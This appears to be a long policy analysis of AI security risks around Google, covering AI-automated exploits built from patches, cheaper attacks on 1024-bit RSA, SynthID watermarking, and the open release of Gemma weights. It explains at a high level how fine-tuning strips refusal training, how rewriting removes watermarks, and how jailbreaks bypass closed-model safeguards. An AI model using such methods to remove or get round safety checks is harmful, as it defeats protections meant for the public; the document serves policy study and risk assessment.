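Attackers can locate the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the program before and after the update to see which lines changed. Turning that information into an attack used to take skill and time, but the attackers in Google's November 2026 report have automated it with an AI framework, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) and *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026).

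A simple model shows why the speed matters. If half of the remaining computers install a patch every h days, the share still exposed after t days is

u = 2^(−t/h)

Suppose h is 10 days, so half of the remaining computers install the patch every 10 days. An attacker who needs 20 days to build an attack finds 25 percent of computers still exposed, while one who needs a single day finds 93 percent exposed. To reduce the one-day attacker's share to 25 percent, half of the remaining computers would have to install the patch every 12 hours. Writing the patch faster doesn't change these figures, because the attacker's work and the installations both start when the patch comes out.

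Software makers have to release patches so that users can install them, which means they can't keep the patches secret. Automatic updates can shorten the delay before users install a patch. Hardened code of the kind CodeMender writes for libwebp can also make some flaws useless to attackers, even on computers that nobody has updated since the hardened code was installed.

### The warning about 1024-bit RSA

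Defenders can sometimes warn users about a weakness years before criminals are likely to exploit it. On 6 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two ways to reduce the resources needed to attack an old form of RSA. RSA is widely used to protect data and sign it digitally. A digital signature lets a computer check, for example, that a software update comes from its maker.

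RSA's security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers multiplied to make a key. A 1024-bit key has just over 300 digits, and a 2048-bit key has more than 600. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) notes that modern systems almost always use 2048 bits or more, which Google DeepMind still considers safe.

The first finding by Google DeepMind's team is that padding, the fixed data many systems add to a message before signing it, stops helping once the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. Earlier in 2026, another team had forged a 1024-bit signature using 1,380 core-years of computing, the work of one processor core for 1,380 years. Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, pointed out that this attack worked only on signatures without padding, whereas people generally use RSA with padding.

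*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that two agents in the experiment wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 distributed experiments, fixing errors without manual debugging. They repeated the forgery in 3.2 days, using 391 core-years of computing. The reduction in computing came mainly from better code and organization rather than a new way to break RSA.

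| Attack on 1024-bit RSA | Reduction in cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a signature, on the earlier team's test key | 3.5 times | Measured with a simulated signing device |
| Forging one when the attacker controls only a 32-byte hash | About 1,600 times | Theoretical estimate |
| Finding the primes of each additional key in a large batch | About 30 times | Theoretical estimate, with no working program yet |

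The forgery also requires about four billion signatures on data the attacker chooses. At 1,000 signatures a second, collecting them would take 46 days, so the owner of the signing device has a good chance of noticing. This form of the attack fails if the device itself computes the hash, a short digital fingerprint of the message.

Antipov reports no attacks on working systems, so the warning came early enough to be useful. Publishing it gave attackers little they could use immediately, and others were already making progress. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher used Claude to break an 896-bit key in September. American guidance has long ruled out creating new signatures with 1024-bit keys, but it still allows systems to check old ones. Attackers can't use the forgery method against a retired key, because it no longer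 signs anything, but if they found its primes, they could sign a false update that an old device would accept. Someone has to replace or reconfigure that device, just as someone has to install a patch.

### Whether cyber defense can keep pace

Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, and one repair to a shared program can protect millions of people. But an attacker may need only one serious flaw, so defenders have to find nearly all of them.

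Suppose a program has 100 flaws that an AI agent could find, and defenders have repaired 80 of them. An attacker whose agent finds five of the 100 at random has about a two in three chance that at least one is still unrepaired. If defenders have repaired 98, the chance falls to about one in ten. The chance may be lower if defenders use the same model as the attacker first, because they are likely to find the same flaws, and higher if the attacker has a newer model.

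Figures on actual attacks don't yet show attackers or defenders winning. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days (flaws exploited before a patch is available) in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These figures predate the strongest current models and leave out attacks based on published patches, which attackers have now automated.

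The flaws that AI finds may also be more dangerous than average, and so more valuable to whoever finds them first. Kovacs reports that Google, in a September 2026 analysis, found them more likely to let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's computer.

Cyber defense can probably keep pace with attacks where one organization writes, updates and runs its own software, as Google does. It is much less likely to keep pace in hospitals and power stations, where finding flaws was never the slowest step in defending their systems.

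### SynthID and AI-made content

Shah and colleagues suggest countering manipulation with tools that detect scams and misinformation. They cite Google's SynthID, which puts a hidden watermark in AI-made images, audio, video and text so that a detector can recognize them.

A language model can often choose among several suitable next words. When marking text, SynthID uses a secret key to give each candidate a score that looks random, and slightly favors words with high scores. Someone with the key can then check whether a text contains more high-scoring words than chance would explain.

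As a simplified example, suppose half the words in ordinary text score high, compared with 60 percent in watermarked text. A watermarked passage of 50 words would have about 30 high-scoring words, but about one in ten ordinary passages of that length would have at least as many by chance. A watermarked passage of 1,000 words would have about 600, which ordinary text would almost never reach. Short messages, including many scams, are therefore the hardest to identify.

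Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that SynthID's watermark did not noticeably lower users' ratings in a test covering nearly 20 million Gemini responses. But translating or thoroughly rewriting a text can remove most of the watermark. A scammer can also use a model that doesn't add one, so its absence doesn't show that a person made something. SynthID is useful for tracing what Google's own models produce, but it offers little protection against a determined manipulator, who can also persuade people with genuine material.

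### Pandemics, where defense is weakest

Shah and colleagues write that defense is especially difficult in biology, and that biological research appears to strongly favor offense. They mostly propose ways to detect outbreaks early, such as scanning public information for signs of disease, as the EPIWATCH system does, or sequencing the genetic material in wastewater to find fragments that are increasing almost exponentially. They also suggest a private way for people to report infections and track their own risk.

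Google's record with such tools is mixed. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels from people's searches. In early 2013 it overestimated flu-related doctor visits by about a factor of two, and Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. The system that Google and Apple built in 2020 to warn phone users of contact with a COVID-19 case did better. British researchers estimated that the app based on it prevented hundreds of thousands of infections in England and Wales by the end of that year. The system did not use AI, and it only helped once doctors could test for the disease.

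Earlier detection does buy time. If the number of infected people doubles every d days, an outbreak grows from n₀ people to n in

t = d × log₂(n / n₀)

Suppose an outbreak starts with 10 people and doubles every five days. A system that detects it at 1,000 infections raises the alarm after about 33 days, and one that detects it at 100 does so after about 17. The extra 16 days can make isolation and testing far more effective. But the first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months to go from the published genome to authorization. To shorten that to weeks, AI would have to speed up clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution as well as vaccine design.

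A deliberate attack could remove even this head start. If an attacker infected 1,000 people in several cities at once, the more sensitive system would have no early stage to detect. For biological weapons, Google therefore has to rely much more on keeping attackers from getting the capability.

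## Gemma: releasing model weights openly

A developer can't keep attackers away from a model that anyone can download. Google publishes such models under the name Gemma and keeps its Gemini models on its own servers. In August, Farabet and Lacombe announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* (2026) that Gemma had passed one billion downloads. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions in two years (*谷歌开源端侧模型家族 Gemma 总下载量破 10 亿次，派生超 10 万个变体*, 2026).

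The newest generation, Gemma 4, came out in April 2026 in sizes from about 2 billion to 31 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, the two smallest models can run offline on a phone, and the larger ones suit consumer graphics cards.

### Which safeguards survive

Only one of the six safeguards in the 2025 paper, the one that doesn't depend on the model, works as well after an open release as before it.

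| Safeguard | Gemini on Google's servers | Gemma on someone else's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works until someone finds a jailbreak | Anyone can remove it with a little further training |
| Capability suppression | Users can't retrain the model to restore the knowledge | Helps only if restoring the knowledge costs more than an attacker can pay |
| Monitoring | Google can read prompts and stop answers | Google sees neither |
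| Access restrictions | Google can vet users and expel them | Google can't exclude anyone |
| Security for model weights | Makes theft harder | Has no purpose, because the weights are public |
| Societal readiness | Protects people whichever model an attacker uses | Protects them equally well |

An open model can also be safe because it was never able to cause severe harm. This kind of safety matters most in biology, where society's defenses are weakest and suppressed knowledge can be easy to restore.

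Refusal training is easy to remove partly because Google wants people to adapt Gemma. Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* (2026), the official documentation, has a section on fine-tuning. A common low-cost method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + BA

- W is a grid of the model's original weights, with d rows and k columns, and W′ is the adapted version.
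- B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. These are the only numbers that training changes.
- r is the rank, which sets the size of the addition.

If d and k are both 5,000, the grid has 25 million weights. At rank 16, training changes only 16 × (5,000 + 5,000), or 160,000 numbers, which is 0.64 percent as many. Kili Technology, a company that sells data-labeling tools, reports that fine-tuning Gemma erodes its safety training, and more so at higher ranks. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken Gemma's refusals even when the developer doesn't intend it to, and attackers can use it for that purpose.

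### What the 2025 paper implies

Shah and colleagues say little about open weights and don't say when a developer should publish them. Their definition of misuse covers people who modify a model as well as people who give it harmful instructions. In a passage on dangerous research, they note that public release is irreversible and that weights are hard to secure afterward, which could make some harms impossible to undo.

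They do argue that the benefits of AGI are so large that giving them up should require significant evidence, and they want a careful cost-benefit analysis wherever safety measures would limit those benefits. A supporter of open release could cite this argument, though it is about AGI in general.

The strategy still implies that developers should release weights only for models that are clearly below the CCLs. Once a model can help cause severe harm, the developer has to keep attackers from accessing that capability, which is impossible if the weights are public.

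An open model also needs a larger safety margin than a closed one. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and today's model scores 64. If better tools and fine-tuning methods add five points a year, it will reach 80 in a little over three years. Google could add safeguards to a Gemini model before then, or withdraw it, but it could do neither to a copy of Gemma that someone had already downloaded, so that copy would become dangerous.

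### What Google tested

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a short set of tests for dangerous knowledge. The team used its own multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a similar test, written by other researchers, on chemical hazards. It concluded that Gemma 3's knowledge in these fields was low, but gave no scores. It reported no test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

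The team kept the tests short because it assumes that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about a weaker one. It reserves deeper tests for models that may pose a heightened risk. But the short tests measure the model's capabilities at release, and anyone with the weights can later train it to do more.

For Gemma 4, Google published even less about dangerous capabilities. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says the models undergo the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini and that the team upheld the commitments in the Frontier Safety Framework. The results it describes cover content safety, such as whether the models produce hate speech or instructions for harmful activities. The team tested the models without outside filters and found minimal violations of Google's policies.

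Those results mostly show how well the models behave as Google released them, and reveal little about what an attacker could do after removing the refusals. The team gives no scores for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, and mentions no tests on maliciously fine-tuned versions. It may have run tests it did not publish.

The Gemma 3 result can't stand in for the missing scores, because the new generation is far more capable.

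| Test | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 42.4 | 84.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.1 | 80.0 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming rating | 110 | 2150 |
| Terminal Bench Hard, tasks on a computer's command line | 4.0 | 36.0 |

The improvements are in science, programming and tool use, all of which an attacker could use, though none of these tests measures the ability to cause harm. Even the smallest Gemma 4 model, which can run on a phone, scores 43.4 on the science questions, slightly better than the largest Gemma 3 model.

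Google could still reasonably argue from its tests of Gemini that Gemma 4 is below the CCLs for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Two months before releasing Gemma 4, it found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below them, and Gemma 4 should be too if it is weaker in every relevant way. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google has not reported testing a version of it trained to do harm.

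This kind of argument also works only if the stronger model passes its tests. Gemini 4 Argon did not clearly pass, so Google can't use its results to clear the next Gemma model. Google will have to test the Gemma model directly or show that it is weaker than an older Gemini model that did pass.

### Training a model to do its worst

A worst-case fine-tuning test comes closer to measuring the risk of an open release. The developer acts as a well-equipped attacker, fine-tunes its own model to be as dangerous as possible, and then measures what the model can do.

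OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, its family of open models. For biology, its researchers collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, giving it access to a web browser. For cyberattacks, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges. They then compared the altered models with other open and closed models.

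The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level in both fields. The altered model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models at the time, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

| Model | Dangerous capabilities with published results | Malicious fine-tuning | Result |
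|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, March 2025 | Knowledge about CBRN weapons | None reported | Low knowledge |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Biology and cyberattacks | Yes | Below o3 |
| Gemma 4, April 2026 | None in the technical report | None reported | No result to compare |

OpenAI's test is much better evidence than Google's because it includes the first thing a serious attacker would do. OpenAI also has more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so few of them could have gone further in 2025. The test can't cover training methods that someone invents later, and it assumes that o3 is safe enough to be the standard for comparison.

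Google had the same concern when it began its framework. In version 1.0, from May 2024, Google DeepMind counted abilities that a model could gain from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning". Malicious fine-tuning is clearly foreseeable for a model with open weights. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says it seeks to test models with suitable scaffolding, computation and "other augmentations", which may or may not include fine-tuning.

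It is also unclear how fully the framework applies to Gemma. Version 3.1 defines frontier models partly as those whose general capabilities approach or exceed those of Google's other models. For non-frontier models, Google says only that it may check whether they need a full assessment.

### The open-release clause

Google normally recommends Security Level 2+ for the weights of a model at a misuse CCL. Under version 3.1, it can also judge security adequate if the benefits of releasing the weights openly "outweigh the risks". Anyone can copy public weights, so the clause in effect waives the recommendation. The clause also covers models that accelerate or automate AI research, for which Google otherwise recommends Security Level 3 or 4.

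The clause is older than version 3.1, and Google has widened its role over time.

| Version | Open release | Comparison with other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | No clause | No rule |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Google may adjust the recommended security level if the benefits outweigh the risks | It may also do so if similar models are widely available and have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks |
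| 3.0, September 2025 | The clause also appears in the criteria for accepting a model's risk | The other models only need to have weaker security, and Google may also consider them when it judges safeguards on use |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The clause also covers models at a Tracked Capability Level | Little change |

Google DeepMind did not list the clause among the key updates when it announced version 2.0. Nothing in the Gemma 3 or Gemma 4 reports suggests that Google has needed it so far, since a model below every threshold is acceptable without it.

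The clause removes only one of two obstacles to openly releasing a more dangerous model. Google must also find that its safeguards on use have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and for a model at a CCL it needs a safety case. In that assessment, it may consider how likely someone is to deactivate the safeguards. Someone almost certainly will if the weights are open, so in an honest safety case Google would have to assume that refusals and filters are gone and find another reason to call the risk acceptable.

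Google makes this decision itself. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might approve its response when a model reached an alert threshold. Since version 3.0, it has referred only to an "appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from GovAI, criticizes this reliance on internal judgment, and the criticism applies especially well to open releases. Google doesn't say what evidence of benefits it needs, how it compares them with a small chance of catastrophe, or whether it would publish its reasoning.

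The comparison is very sensitive to estimates that nobody can make precisely. A simple version is to release the weights if

B > pH

where B is the benefit, H is the harm of a catastrophe, and p is the probability that the release causes one. Suppose the benefit is worth $5 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The release is worthwhile if p is below 0.5 percent. If one expert estimates 0.1 percent and another 2 percent, they reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

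The benefits and the harm would also fall on different people. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on the company's open-source blog, describes open technology as good for the company, its users and the world. That is a legitimate reason to publish models, but it gives Google an interest in a high estimate of B. Most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say.

### What openness offers

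Researchers can use open weights for experiments that Google would not allow on Gemini. Lee and colleagues, for example, had to change the weights of Gemma-2-2B to test their unlearning method. Google used Gemma 3 to build ShieldGemma 2, which other developers can use to detect violent, dangerous or sexually explicit images.

Other sciences also benefit from open weights. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs. This example also shows why it is hard to suppress dangerous knowledge in an open model, since a model with little knowledge of biology would be a poor starting point for such work.

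Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) argues that open models give people free access to powerful and often expensive technology, which lets more of them compete and innovate. Meta had a stake in this argument, since it published the weights of its own main models at the time. But the argument is sound, because a small company that can run Gemma doesn't depend on the prices and terms of a few large suppliers.

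Google's *Gemma 4* emphasizes control over data and infrastructure. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to Google. Its security team can also use the model to search the hospital's code for flaws without sending the code to anyone or getting Google's approval, which the Fairwind Program requires. Open models are therefore most useful to the small defenders that Fairwind leaves out, though they still get a weaker model than Argon.

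### A release that nobody can undo

Google acknowledged in the Gemma 3 report that publishing weights is irreversible. Suppose it discovers six months after a release that a cheap fine-tuning method lets a model guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. If the model were Gemini, Google could block the relevant requests or switch the model off. With Gemma, it could delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to remove theirs, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

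Google might also be slow to learn of misuse. In March 2025, it said it had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma, and it continues to monitor how people use the models. But it can mostly see only what people publish, such as modified versions and research papers. It can't see the prompts of someone who misuses the model on a private computer, so a lack of reports is much weaker evidence of a lack of misuse for Gemma than for Gemini.

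Releasing model weights openly is as irreversible as having them stolen, but defenders know about a release and can use the model to look for weaknesses.

### The marginal-risk rule

In March 2025, Google expected Gemma 3 to have a "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger and more powerful open models were already available. This argument is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what attackers can already do. Google now allows the same reasoning for models that reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

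Withholding Gemma's weights protects nobody if an attacker can already download an equally good model. But small increases in what attackers can do can add up when each developer compares its model with the last one released.

Suppose the world has one successful major attack a year, and three developers each refuse to publish any model that would add more than 0.5 attacks a year. Each new open model is slightly better than the last.

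| Release | Attacks a year before | Attacks a year after | Added by this release | Added in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Developer B | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Developer C | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Developer A again | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Developer B again | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

B justifies its release by pointing to A's model, C points to B's, and A then points to C's. None of them breaks the limit, yet the number of attacks triples. A fixed starting point would prevent this. Measured against the original rate of one attack a year, B's first release would already add 0.8 attacks a year and fail the test.

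Google defines the misuse CCLs against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI, so a model can reach a CCL even if every rival is equally capable. Google uses the moving baseline afterward, when it decides whether to accept the risk. It could limit the accumulation of risk by also publishing an estimate of the total risk at that stage.

The rule has another weakness when a developer compares an open model with a closed one. Suppose Google publishes a model because a rival's chatbot can easily be jailbroken to give the same dangerous help. If the rival fixes the jailbreak two months later, Google's justification no longer holds, but the weights are still public. A developer should therefore compare an open release only with other open models, since their weights can't be withdrawn either.

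The hardware that open models need also matters when comparing them. In June 2026, seven open models ranked above the largest Gemma 4 model on Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between two anonymous answers. All seven had at least 744 billion parameters. The largest Gemma 4 model fits into about 19 gigabytes of memory when compressed, whereas a model with 744 billion parameters would need about 460 gigabytes at the same compression. Gemma may therefore add little to what a group that can rent a server can already do, but more to what a person with one good graphics card can do.

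### How far open models trail closed ones

The strength of a marginal-risk argument depends on how capable the best open models are. Kili Technology cites an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that open models were about four months behind closed ones in early 2026.

The Arena results, which Google includes in the Gemma 4 report, also suggest a small gap. Each model has a rating, and a model with a lead of D points should win a comparison with probability

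P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Model | Weights | Overall rank | Rating | How often the top model should beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 1 | 1508 | Not applicable |
| GLM 5.1 | Open | 15 | 1475 | 55% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | Open | 43 | 1451 | 58% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Open | 157 | 1366 | 69% |

These figures probably understate the gap on difficult tasks, because people choosing between two answers may not notice a difference in expertise. A model can write answers that people like almost as much as another model's and still be much worse at breaking into a network. The four-month estimate is more useful, but it also describes general ability rather than the ability to cause harm.

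If the four-month gap still held, an open model comparable to Gemini 4 Argon would appear around February 2027. Argon's refusals, filters and account bans would keep stopping people from misusing Argon, but an attacker could get similar help from the open model. The closed model's safeguards would have delayed the attacker by a few months.

The gap in dangerous capabilities could also be wider. An open model that matches Argon in programming may know less about pathogens if its developer filtered the training data well. Google can't assume this, because it has no control over what other developers remove.

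### Dependence on other developers

Shah and colleagues warn that attackers can switch to a less secure system. Some of the hackers Google tracks already use open models. Google DeepMind says in its framework that its security recommendations will work only if the whole frontier AI field applies them.

This fact supports two opposite policies. Shah and colleagues want broad agreement on safety standards so that competition doesn't cause a race to the bottom. The marginal-risk rule instead gives Google a reason to accept weaker protection when a competitor's protection is weak. Both policies can make sense at once, since Google can't secure another company's model and gains little safety by acting alone. But each time Google uses the rule to publish a more capable model, it gives the next developer a stronger precedent and makes agreement harder to reach.

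*Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, proposes a tiered alternative. Developers would decide how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and the context of the risk, and would restrict access where misuse is a credible threat. For Gemma, Google could release the small models first and hold back the largest until it had trained a copy to do harm and published the results. In the meantime, researchers who needed the largest model could apply to use it on Google's servers, where Google could still switch it off.
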